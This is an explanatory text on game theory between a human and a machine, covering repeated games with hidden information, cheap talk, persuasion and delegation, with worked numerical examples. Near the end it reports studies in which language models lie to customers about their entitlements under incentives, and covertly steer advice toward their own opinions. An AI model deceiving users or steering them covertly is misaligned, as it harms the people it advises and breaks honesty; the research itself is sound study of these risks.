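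The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began studying such games in the 1960s. Renault (2018) introduces the subject with several of their examples in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. One of these examples also works as a game between partners, so it can show the effect of changing only the players' goals.

### The two-state game

The world is in state A or state B, with equal probability, and stays there. The human knows the state and the machine does not. In each round she picks a row while the machine picks a column. The payoffs are:

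| | State A, Left | State A, Right | State B, Left | State B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After each round, both players see the row and the column, but the machine does not see the payoff until the game is over. (Otherwise the first payoff of 1 would give the state away.) In the shared version, both players receive the number in the table. In the opposed version, the human receives it and the machine pays it. With best play, the human's average payoff per round is:

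| Who knows the state | Shared payoffs | Opposed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 1 | 0 |
| **Only the human, 1 round** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Only the human, 2 rounds** | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| **Only the human, 3 rounds** | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| **Only the human, very many rounds** | close to 1 | close to 1/4 |
| **Neither** | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If both players know the state, partners choose Top and Left in state A and Bottom and Right in state B, and they earn 1 every time. An opponent that knows the state chooses Right in A and Left in B, so the human earns 0 with either row.

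If neither player knows the state, partners can always play Top and Left, earning 1 when the state is A and 1/2 on average. Against an opponent, the human can choose her row by tossing a coin. Whichever column the machine picks, she then earns 1 only if the state and her row both match it, which happens a quarter of the time. The machine can keep her average from exceeding 1/4 by tossing a coin too.

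Now suppose that only the human knows. With a partner, she plays Top in A and Bottom in B. The machine has to guess in the first round and is right half the time, but her first move tells it the state, so they earn 1 in every later round. Over T rounds they earn

1/2 + (T − 1) = T − 1/2.

No plan does better, because the machine picks its first column before it has seen anything. In the paperclip game, the human sometimes had to give up a little to teach the machine, but here the move that teaches it is also the best move.

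In a single round, she should follow the state whether the machine is a partner or an opponent. An opposing machine then loses 1 if it plays Left in state A or Right in state B, so she expects 1/2 whichever move it chooses. The machine can keep her from getting more by tossing a coin to choose its move.

The difference appears in the second round. An opponent that has seen her play Top will play Right from then on, so her total stays at 1/2 however long the game lasts. If she instead ignores what she knows and tosses a coin every round, she earns 1/4 per round and has more than 1/2 after three rounds.

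She does better still if she tosses a coin at first and uses her secret in the last round, when the machine has no time left to respond. To check this for two rounds, suppose that her first row matches the state with probability s, where s is at least 1/2. She expects s/2 from that round. The machine then believes one state has probability s, and in the last round it can hold her to 1 − s by guarding against that state. Her total is

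s/2 + 1 − s = 1 − s/2,

which is highest at s = 1/2, where her first move reveals nothing. She earns 1/4 and then 1/2, for an average of 3/8. With three rounds, the same plan earns 1 in total, or 1/3 per round. With four, a small early leak pays. If her first row matches the state four times in seven, and she continues as well as possible, she earns 9/7, or about 1.29, compared with 1.25 if she hides the state until the last round.

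### Why the secret stops paying

Over many rounds, she can't earn much more than 1/4 per round, however she leaks information about the state. Let p be the machine's current probability that the state is A. If her next row doesn't depend on the state, the most she can guarantee is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. She gets this by playing Top with probability 1 − p. To earn more, she has to let her row depend on the state, but then the machine updates p when it sees her row.

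The total change in p is limited. The average of what the machine will believe tomorrow equals what it believes today, a property that makes p a *martingale*. Since p also has to stay between 0 and 1, its squared changes over the whole game add up to at most 1/4 on average. She can use up this allowance early, late or a little at a time, but she cannot renew it. Renault gives a general bound that, in this game, limits her average over T rounds to

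1/4 + 1/√T.

The bound is 0.35 per round for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000. It is loose for short games. Hiding the state until the last of 100 rounds earns only 0.2525 per round.

The machine can hold her to this long-run average without knowing anything about her strategy. It tracks two shares of the rounds played so far. The share that ended in Top and Left is her average payoff if the state is A, and the share that ended in Bottom and Right is her average payoff if the state is B. The machine tries to keep both shares from settling above 1/4. If the first exceeds 1/4 by x and the second by y, it plays Left with probability y/(x + y). For example, if the shares are 30% and 27%, the excesses are 5 and 2 points, so it plays Left with probability 2/7. A theorem David Blackwell published in 1956 guarantees that the expected excess is at most 2/√T after T rounds, whatever she does.

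### When to hide, reveal or half-reveal

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers every game of this kind with finitely many states and actions. Let u(p) be the value of one round if the human doesn't use her secret and the machine's belief is p. In the two-state game, u(p) = p(1 − p). The theorem is that her average payoff over many rounds approaches the *concave envelope* of u, written cav u(p), the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u.

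The envelope is the shape of a string stretched over the top of the graph of u. Where the graph bulges upwards, as p(1 − p) does everywhere, the string lies on the graph, and she should reveal nothing. Where the graph dips, the string passes above it, and she can reach the height of the string by revealing just enough to move the machine's belief to one of the two points where the string touches the graph. She can produce any pair of beliefs that average to the prior, because she decides how strongly her moves depend on the state.

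In another of Aumann and Maschler's examples, the human should reveal the state completely. She loses 1 for Bottom and Right in state A, or for Top and Left in state B, and nothing otherwise. If she hides the state, she loses 1/4 per round on average. If she plays Top in A and Bottom in B, the machine learns the state at once, but she loses nothing whichever column it picks. Opposed goals therefore do not always call for secrecy, because the machine's knowledge hurts her only if the machine can use it.

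In a third example, the machine does best by leaking only part of what it knows. It now has three columns. Left gives the human 4 in state A and nothing in B, while Middle gives her nothing in A and 4 in B. Under Right, she gains 2 if her row matches the state (Top for A, Bottom for B) and loses 2 if it doesn't. The states are again equally likely.

If the machine learns the state, it plays Middle in A and Left in B, and she gets nothing. If she ignores the state, the machine plays Right, and she gets nothing on average. Suppose instead that she picks the matching row with probability 3/4, the other row with probability 1/4, and keeps the same row for the whole game. A machine that sees Top now believes that the state is A with probability 3/4. Her average payoffs are

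- Left: 0.75 × 4 = 3
- Middle: 0.25 × 4 = 1
- Right: 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1

so she earns at least 1 per round, and the same holds for Bottom by symmetry. The machine knows enough to make Right a poor choice, but too little to choose safely between Left and Middle.

Researchers have since relaxed some of the theorem's conditions. The theorem concerns a secret that never changes, so the machine's belief eventually settles and the human stops revealing anything. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) studies games in which the state can change during play, and finds that with the payoffs p(1 − p) she still has no reason to reveal it. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) considers long-run payoffs other than the average, and proves that she can still guarantee the concave envelope and no more. For some payoff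 functions, however, the machine may be unable to limit her to that amount.

### Two planners instead of one

When the players shared a goal, one coordinator wrote both players' rules, so it knew how to interpret each of the human's moves. Opponents need separate planners, and neither planner sees the other's rules. The machine's belief therefore depends on a guess about the human's strategy. If her move follows the state, the machine can conclude from Top that the state is A, but if she tosses a coin, it learns nothing about the state from seeing Top.

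A wrong guess about how she plays can hurt the machine badly. Suppose the state is A, and the machine is sure that her moves follow the state. She opens with Bottom, which earns her nothing. The machine concludes that the state is B and plays Left from then on, so she switches to Top and earns 1 in every remaining round. If the machine never reconsiders, she earns T − 1 over T rounds, only 1/2 less than she would have earned on average with a partner. The machine's guess is sound only if she can't gain by proving it wrong, which is the condition that equilibrium places on beliefs.

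Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, found a way to plan without settling the guess first. They imagine a game in which each planner can see the rules both planners wrote for earlier rounds, so both can calculate the same belief from those rules and the public facts. The solution works backwards from the last round, as the coordinator's did, but it takes two calculations. In one, the machine's planner chooses its rule first in each round, and the human's planner responds. In the other, the human's planner chooses first.

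The two calculations can give different answers. The *upper value* of a game is what the human earns if the machine has to fix its strategy first, and the *lower value* is what she earns if she has to fix hers first. Kartik and Nayyar prove that the two values of the imagined game always lie between those of the real one:

lower (real) ≤ lower (imagined) ≤ upper (imagined) ≤ upper (real).

If the real game has an equilibrium, all four numbers are equal and the calculation gives the exact value. If it has no equilibrium, the calculation still gives a limit on what each side can guarantee.

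Randomising often removes the gap between the upper and lower values. In the two-state game, suppose neither player knows the state and both must choose without randomising. If the human announces her row first, the machine picks the column where that row gives her 0 in both states. If the machine announces its column first, she earns 1/2. Once both can randomise, the order no longer matters and she earns 1/4. With a shared goal, there is always a best plan without randomising, so the coordinator here has to consider only four rules for the human. In the opposed game, her planner has to choose two probabilities, one for each state, from a continuous range.

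The two values are also equal when both players remember what they have learned and one of them knows the whole situation and everything the other has seen. In this case, Kartik and Nayyar's method gives the better-informed player an equilibrium strategy that depends only on the current state and the public belief.

The less-informed player needs more than a belief about the state. In the two-state game, the machine's belief stays at 1/2 while the human tosses coins, and its expected loss is 1/4 whichever column it plays, so the belief gives it no reason to prefer either. But if it settled on Left, she could switch to playing Top in every round and gain 1/2 on average. The machine prevents this by using its two tallies, which record how much she has already gained in each state.

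If both players have secrets, a gap may remain between what the human can guarantee and what the machine can hold her to, even when they randomise. Renault describes a game, due to Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, in which the human and the machine each know one half of the state and play without end. She can guarantee no more than −1/4 per round, and the machine cannot hold her below 0. The payoff she should expect depends on who must commit to a strategy first. The game does have a single value for any fixed number of rounds.

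A human may have a machine on her side while an opponent watches them both. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games*, extend the method to competing teams, with one planner for each team. Partners who have agreed on their strategies can infer what each other knows from their moves, but an adversary may be able to do the same. In the two-state game, a human who opens with Top to inform her partner also informs anyone else who is watching, so the team has to weigh the benefit of informing the partner against the harm of informing the opponent.

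Games with partly conflicting goals are harder in another way, because they have no single value to calculate. Deepanshu Vasal, Achilleas Anastasopoulos and colleagues looked for *structured equilibria*, in which each player acts only on their current private information and the public belief instead of the whole history. This keeps the strategies from growing as the game goes on. However, in every round, each player's rule must be the best response to beliefs that already assume this rule. Kartik and Nayyar point out that backward methods of this kind can fail, because a rule that satisfies the condition may not exist.

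### How much harder is competition to compute?

Team problems in which several players collect private observations are NEXP-complete even without an opponent. In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) proved that competition between teams moves the problem into a class that is harder than NEXP, unless the two classes turn out to be the same.

Partners ask whether some set of strategies earns them a positive payoff, and a computer can check a proposed set by working out its payoff. The problem is harder for a team with opponents, which asks whether it has strategies that earn a positive payoff whatever the other team does. To check a proposed set, the computer has to consider all the other team's replies, which is a hard problem in itself. The resulting class, NEXP^NP, consists of the problems that a computer could solve with NEXP methods if it also had an *oracle*,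 an imaginary device that instantly answers any question from the class NP.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk's proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. Two teammates need a way to cover an enormous square grid with tiles, following rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Each is separately given a position and must name the tile that goes there. Neither knows whether the other was given the same position or a neighbouring one, so they can be sure of passing only if both have the same correct tiling in mind. In the competitive version, the first team's tiling must also end with a row from which the second team cannot start a correct tiling of its own.

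The proof of hardness applies to teams of at least two, because the puzzle relies on questioning teammates separately. It does not show that a game between one human and one machine is this hard. Allen's *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* reaches the same complexity class for competing teams of any size, but under a particular definition of rational competition.

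Competitive games are much easier to solve when no information is hidden. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) collects results on games of chance in which two opponents take turns. For one standard type, in which play is certain to end, deciding the winner is in both NP and coNP, so whichever player wins, there is a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast way to solve these games in general, but their complexity is far below NEXP. The great difficulty arises when players must act on different private observations.

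These are worst-case results about classes of games. A few lines of algebra are enough to solve a game with a single fixed secret and a small payoff table, such as the two-state game.

### When the opponent can choose the prior

The calculations so far assume that the machine knows the true odds of each state, but an opponent may be able to change them. Suppose that the state has been A nine times in ten, and the machine plays a single round against a human who follows the state. If it relies on those odds, it plays Right and loses 0.1 on average. But if the human can influence the state, she will make it B, play Bottom and win 1. A machine that chooses its move by tossing a coin loses 0.5 on average in either state. This is 0.4 more than it would lose by playing Right if the old odds still hold, but 0.5 less if she has chosen the state.

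*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies this problem in games where one team knows the type and the other does not. The uninformed team's regret for each type is how much better it could have done against the same opponent strategy if it had known the type. In a *minimax-regret equilibrium*, the uninformed team minimizes its largest regret across all types, while the informed team plays its best response for each type.

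Maximising the worst payoff is a more familiar precaution than minimising regret. But if one type is bad for the uninformed team whatever the team does, that type can determine the team's choice even though the team can do little about it. Regret doesn't count losses that the team could not have avoided.

Minimising regret over all types has its own weakness, because a very unlikely type counts as much as a common one. As a compromise, Aggarwal and How choose a threshold and assume that any type or group of types with a probability at or below it will not rise above it, while the other probabilities can change in any way. For example, suppose five types have probabilities of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.12, and the threshold is 0.12. The opponent can then raise the third type from 0.15 to certainty, but cannot raise either of the last two above 0.12.

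They illustrate the options with a small game that has three types, with probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%. The uninformed player has five actions. Three are specialists, each of which is best for one type and bad for at least one other. The remaining two are all-rounders, of which the first has the smaller worst-case regret and the second does better on the two common types. The table shows how often four kinds of player would choose each action, with a threshold of 15% for the last two:

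| How the player treats the prior | Specialist for the 25% type | Specialist for the 70% type | Specialist for the 5% type | First all-rounder | Second all-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusts it fully** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ignores it and minimises regret** | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0 |
| **Trusts only that the rare type is rare, and minimises regret** | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
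| **Trusts only that the rare type is rare, and maximises the worst payoff** | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |

The player who ignores the prior spends 39% of the time preparing for a type that almost never occurs. The compromise avoids this. It earns an average of 0.735 over all the priors that the threshold allows, compared with 0.696 for the player who maximises the worst payoff. But under the least favourable of those priors, it earns 0.435, compared with that player's 0.627. The choice between the last two rows therefore depends on whether the player expects the odds to drift or an enemy to set them.

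Aggarwal and How also tested the methods in a simulated game of capture the flag. Three attackers try to reach a flag that two defenders protect. The flag is at the end of one of three corridors, and the attackers cannot see which until they get close. They initially assign the flag a 10% probability of being in the left corridor, 35% in the right and 55% in the middle. The threshold is again 15%. The attackers are neural networks that learn by trial and error against fixed defenders. The experiment compared four training methods against three sets of defenders, and repeated each comparison 24 times.

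Attackers who trained with the compromise had lower worst-case regret than attackers who trusted the prior, against all three sets of defenders. The difference was 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where a capture scores 1 and a failure −1, which corresponds to 7 to 9 percentage points in the chance of a capture. The two groups of attackers had about the same average payoff. Attackers who trained with the compromise also had clearly lower regret than attackers who ignored the prior, against two of the three sets of defenders.

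The attackers who measured danger by regret had no consistent advantage over those who maximised the worst payoff under the same threshold. Preparing for a change in the odds seems to have mattered more in this experiment than the choice between regret and payoff. All the attackers began as copies of one scripted strategy that sweeps the corridors, and Aggarwal and How note that a different starting point might change some of the comparisons.

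## How much can the machine's advice reveal when goals differ a little?

A machine that shares the human's goal can tell her what it knows, and she can believe it. If the machine is her opponent, she should ignore its messages, because it would choose whichever one hurt her most. Many advisers fall between these extremes. A robo-advisor may be built both to help its client do well and to earn its company commissions on a fund, so its goal is best met when she buys a little more of that fund than she should.

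In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such an adviser can convey through *cheap talk*. Cheap talk consists of messages that bind nobody, that the listener cannot check, and that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff.

### Why a small bias rules out full honesty

Let ω be the share of her savings that the client should put in the fund, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The machine sees ω and sends a message, and the client then chooses a share a. She loses (a − ω)² and the machine loses (a − ω − b)², where b is the machine's *bias*, which both players know. If b = 0.12 and ω = 0.40, the client's ideal share is 0.40 and the machine's is 0.52.

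Suppose the machine always reported ω exactly and the client believed it. When ω was 0.40, the machine could get its preferred share by reporting 0.52, so honesty is not an equilibrium. If the client subtracted 0.12 from every report, the machine would do better to report 0.64. No code that reveals ω exactly can be an equilibrium, however small b is, because the machine would gain by sending the message that stands for a slightly higher share.

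Vague messages can survive in equilibrium because the machine can't use them to exaggerate slightly. Suppose there are only two messages, "low" and "high", and each leads the client to a particular share. The machine prefers whichever share is closer to ω + b, so it sends "low" for every ω below some cut-off and "high" for every ω above it. Each message therefore covers an interval. In *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2015), Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici prove that equilibrium messages cover intervals whatever the probabilities of ω. They also show that the shares the client might choose must be more than 2b apart. If ω equals the lower of two shares, the machine wants a share b higher, so it would prefer the higher of the two if they were less than 2b apart.

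### Finding the intervals

Within an interval, every ω is equally likely, so the client chooses the midpoint. Consider a cut-off t between an interval of length ℓ and the next one up, of length ℓ′. The two midpoints are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. At the cut-off, the machine wants t + b and must be indifferent between them, so they must be equally far from t + b:

ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b, which gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

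Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. Advice to buy less goes against the machine's interest and can be fairly precise, while advice to buy more has to be vague. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to

Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

The first interval must have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.12, the left side is 0.48 with two intervals and 1.44 with three, so the machine can use at most two messages. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. If ω is below 0.26, the machine sends "low" and the client buys 0.13. Otherwise it sends "high" and she buys 0.63. At the cut-off, the machine's preferred purchase is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both 0.13 and 0.63.

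The machine's advice can separate ω into two intervals only if b < 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, the machine can convey nothing and the client always buys 0.5, even though they still agree that she should buy more when ω is higher. Even when the fund is worthless to her, the ideal purchase for a machine with a bias of 1/4 is 0.25, which is as close to 0.5 as it is to 0, so the machine gains nothing by reporting that the fund is worthless.

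The table gives the largest number of intervals for several biases. The typical error is the square root of the client's average loss:

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Client's average loss | Typical error in her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | No limit | 0 | 0 |
| **0.01** | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.06 |
| **0.04** | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.11 |
| **0.08** | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.16 |
| **0.12** | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.19 |
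| **0.25 or more** | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.29 |

When the client and the machine disagree by one percentage point, the client's typical error is about six points, but she would lose only b² if she let the machine choose for her.

These are the best cases. There is also an equilibrium with each smaller number of intervals, down to *babbling*, in which the messages have nothing to do with ω and the client ignores them. Before either player knows ω, both prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria consist of intervals for a much wider class of payoffs. The theorem is correct, but their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) fixed in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

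Advice about several things at once can be more precise. Sarıtaş and colleagues show that equilibrium messages need not be intervals when the hidden fact has more than one dimension. Suppose a travel assistant knows the quality ratings of two hotels, which are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and does best when the client overrates both by b. Overrating both by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the assistant can report that difference exactly, even if b is too large for it to say anything credible about either hotel alone.

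### What commitment changes

The client chooses the average value of ω given the message she receives, so her errors average to zero and the machine's average loss equals hers plus b². The machine cannot change b², so before it sees ω, its average loss is lowest if she will be as well informed as possible. It gains from exaggerating only once it knows ω.

Under *commitment*, the machine fixes its rule for sending messages in advance, which removes this incentive. Sarıtaş and colleagues prove that the machine then reveals everything, even though its bias is unchanged. With b = 0.12, its average loss falls from 0.0496 to 0.0144, and the human's from 0.0352 to 0.

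Commitment does not always lead to honesty. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, so she convicts only if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Before seeing any evidence, she puts it at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but by law he must report the full results.

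If he could only make unsupported claims, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him and always acquit. If his investigation revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. It then points to guilt with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and half of the defendants it points to are guilty. That is just enough for the judge, so she convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

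The solution uses the same stretched string as Aumann and Maschler's repeated games. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the judge's belief is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or above. A string stretched over this graph rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the two problems are mathematically analogous, because the informed player's early moves in a very long game barely affect the average payoff and so serve only as signals.

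The judge gains nothing from this, because she reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, just as she would if she acquitted everyone. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, argue that she could therefore bargain. She would lose nothing by ignoring the investigation, but the prosecutor would get no convictions, so she could demand a more informative one. In their view, most of the prosecutor's leverage comes from proposing the rule first, and he will keep that advantage in repeated dealings only if something binds him to his proposal. They define commitment as the sender choosing a rule before learning the fact, truthfully telling the receiver what the rule is, and then following it.

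### When commitment adds nothing

In a common-payoff game, the best pair of strategies is already an equilibrium, so commitment may help the players settle on it but cannot improve on it. In a finite zero-sum game, which side commits first doesn't matter as long as both can randomise. Kamenica and Lin (2024) make the same point about messages in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*. A partner does best by revealing everything and an opponent by revealing nothing, and each can do so in an equilibrium without commitment.

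In mixed-motive games, commitment usually helps the sender. Kamenica and Lin draw every payoff at random between 0 and 1 and calculate how often it doesn't help. When there are many possible facts, commitment doesn't help in about 1/4 of games if the receiver has two possible actions, and in about 1/27 if the receiver has three.

They also prove that, apart from exceptional coincidences, commitment is valuable exactly when a committed sender would want to randomise, as the prosecutor does with innocent defendants. So a school that gains from committing to a grading policy must prefer to give different grades to some equally good students. The theorem requires a finite number of facts and actions. In Crawford and Sobel's model, where both are continuous, the machine gains from commitment without randomising, because it then tells the truth.

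### Truth, hiding or misinformation

Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, analyse what a committed sender will do when the receiver is trying to identify a fact. They call it *hiding* when the sender gives several facts the same message, and *misinformation* when the sender sometimes, at random, gives one fact the message it usually gives another.

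When there are two possible facts, the answer depends on which of the receiver's mistakes benefit the sender. Suppose that a fund suits 30% of clients, so that a client without advice will not buy it. The machine's best policy is then:

| Which mistakes benefit the machine? | Best policy with commitment |
|---|---|
| **Neither wrong purchases nor missed ones** | Tell the truth |
| **Missed purchases, at least as much as wrong ones** | Reveal nothing |
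| **Wrong purchases, more than missed ones** | Misinform |

Suppose the client gains 1 from the right decision and nothing from the wrong one, and the machine gains the same plus a commission k if she buys. If k is below 1, the machine would rather she did not buy an unsuitable fund, so it tells the truth even without commitment. If k is above 1, it behaves like the prosecutor. With commitment, it recommends the fund to every client it suits and to three in seven of the others, but without commitment its advice conveys nothing.

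A small conflict of goals always makes advice about how much to buy less informative, but it does not affect yes-or-no advice. The machine cannot exaggerate a yes-or-no answer slightly, and a large exaggeration is not worthwhile when the commission is small.

A machine can hide part of what it knows without randomising only if there are at least three possible facts. For example, it might report one kind of fault accurately but give two others the same label. Kazıklı and colleagues also prove that if the sender's payoff changes without jumps as the receiver's belief changes, the sender reveals either everything or nothing. Misinformation depends on a jump, such as the one at 0.5, where a tiny change in the judge's belief turns an acquittal into a conviction.

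### Language models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put language models in the machine's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. The paper modelled their advice as cheap talk rather than persuasion because such advisers usually have the facts before they write, and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. Each model received ω, the bias and the payoffs, and wrote one message. Its instructions were neutral, told it to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty.

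The original plan called for 12,000 messages, covering four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), five biases and 200 values of ω for each combination. The researchers then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Further variations brought the total to 39,569 calls. The receiver was a statistical program that learned what each model's messages implied about ω.

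The table shows how much the messages revealed, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. It leaves out Llama, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages:

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **0.01** | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| **0.04** | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| **0.08** | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| **0.12** | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than in equilibrium. Whether the instructions stressed payoff or honesty made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than they would in equilibrium.

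The messages were informative but not literally true, because the models typically reported ω plus their bias. With b = 0.01, 99.5% of the messages were within 0.002 of that sum. A client who knows this can subtract the bias and recover ω, so the exaggeration gains the machine nothing. A client who took the messages at face value would choose the action that is best for the machine. With b = 0.12, she would lose at most 0.0144 on average, less than the 0.0352 she would lose in equilibrium.

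Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. Depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 stated a correct interval in 65% to 80% of its messages, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84% to 99%. The rates for Kimi-K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 20% to 64%, while the four older models almost never stated one. So some models could produce the equilibrium messages, but did not use them until they were given the number of intervals.

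The models may have remembered the formula instead of working it out. To check this, the researchers told them to expect two more intervals than are possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2%.

The receiver adjusted to whatever the models wrote, so vagueness only made its estimates worse, and the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 comparisons. We therefore cannot conclude that the models gave up a payoff to be honest. The equilibrium intervals are a best response to a client who expects them, but the models did not face such a client. The experiment cannot show what they would do if vagueness increased their payoff.

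The measurement was also wrong at first because the original program read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and mistook GPT-5.5's seven-interval messages for a two-interval code. The researchers found the error by checking the messages' text.

### When language models talk to each other

Cheap talk can also be about what a player intends to do. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had small language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. In most cases, the messages made the rate of cooperation steadier from round to round.

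*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) extended this to four games, ranging from conflicting to aligned interests. Across 19,200 pairs of players, messages reduced how often a player changed its action between rounds, from 63.8% to 18.9%. Both players chose the cooperative action more often, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game, and average payoffs rose in all four games.

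In theory, such messages should have no effect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other promises. Repeated play can make promises credible, but that probably doesn't fully explain the improvement here. Without messages, two of the four models switched actions almost every round, even in a game where one action was always best. Much of the improvement came from stopping this switching, so it is weak evidence that the models were exchanging information strategically. All four models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

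### Are the models deceptive?

In a cheap-talk equilibrium, the client may learn little, but she isn't deceived, because she knows how the machine chooses its messages and so doesn't misread them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests for deception in a more realistic setting, where a model serves customers on behalf of a company. To separate lies from ignorance, the researchers first ask a neutral question to confirm that the model has the correct information about what a customer is entitled to, and then give it an incentive to deny the entitlement. Across eighteen models, the amount of lying varied substantially with the model family and the subject. The openness in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' number game therefore does not carry over reliably to customer service.

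A model may also have a bias that nobody gave it. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) makes a model choose a side on a personal question, then compares the advice it gives to users who lean towards either side. This separates the influence of the user's opinion on the advice from that of the model's own opinion. According to the paper, models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the client knows the machine's bias, b. If she instead thought b was equally likely to be 0 or 0.12, a report of 0.52 from a machine that adds its bias to the true value could mean that the true value is 0.52 or 0.40. Her best guess would be about 0.46, which is off by about 0.06 in either case.

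## When should the human let the machine decide?

A client who asks a robo-advisor with a bias of 0.12 how much of a fund to buy loses 0.0352 on average, even in the most informative equilibrium. If she lets it decide, it buys 0.12 more than she would like every time, but she loses only 0.12² = 0.0144, so she does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal prefers delegating a decision to a better-informed agent over making it herself after hearing from him, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

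### Advice or delegation

In the fund example, the client's ideal share ω is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the machine's messages divide this range into N intervals, her average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

If the N intervals were equal, she would lose 1/(12N²). The bias makes them unequal, which adds to her loss. With two or more intervals, the added loss is at least b², which is her entire loss if she delegates. So whenever the machine's advice is useful, she does better by letting the machine decide.

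Once b reaches 1/4, the advice is worthless, and a client who keeps the decision loses 1/12 on average. Delegation is better than that if b² < 1/12, or b < 0.289. With a larger bias, she should ignore the machine and decide alone. (The calculation lets the machine borrow to buy more than her whole savings. If it cannot borrow, delegation costs her slightly less.)

The threshold of 0.289 is also the standard deviation of ω, which is the typical size of her error when she decides alone. She should therefore delegate if the machine's bias is smaller than her typical error. If she already knows that ω is between 0.4 and 0.6, her typical error is only 0.058. Her loss from delegating to the machine with a bias of 0.12 would still be 0.0144, but her loss from choosing 0.5 herself would now be only 0.0033.

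*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's values are almost identical to hers. In the fund example, however small the agent's bias, there is some decision the principal understands well enough to make better than the agent would. For a particular set of decisions, she may still do better with a capable but misaligned agent than with a less capable one that is perfectly aligned.

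She also has to judge the bias correctly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who can either put effort into studying a decision or hand it to an AI system without that effort, and shows how mistaken beliefs about the system's alignment distort that choice. A client who thinks the bias is 0.12 when it is 0.4 will delegate and lose 0.16, nearly twice what she would lose by ignoring the machine.

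### Why giving up control can help

A client who keeps the decision gets only vague advice, so her errors are unpredictable and often large. If the machine decides instead, it doesn't have to persuade her and can act on all its information, which leaves her with a small, constant error. The machine's average loss also falls, from 0.0496 to 0.

Delegation works only if the human cannot take the decision back. If she can sell whatever extra the machine buys, it will buy even more to compensate, and its purchases will then serve only as messages to her. In *Lecture 4* of his MIT notes on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) explains the difference in terms of commitment. The receiver of cheap talk always does what is best for her given what she has learned. Delegation removes that requirement, which makes more outcomes possible.

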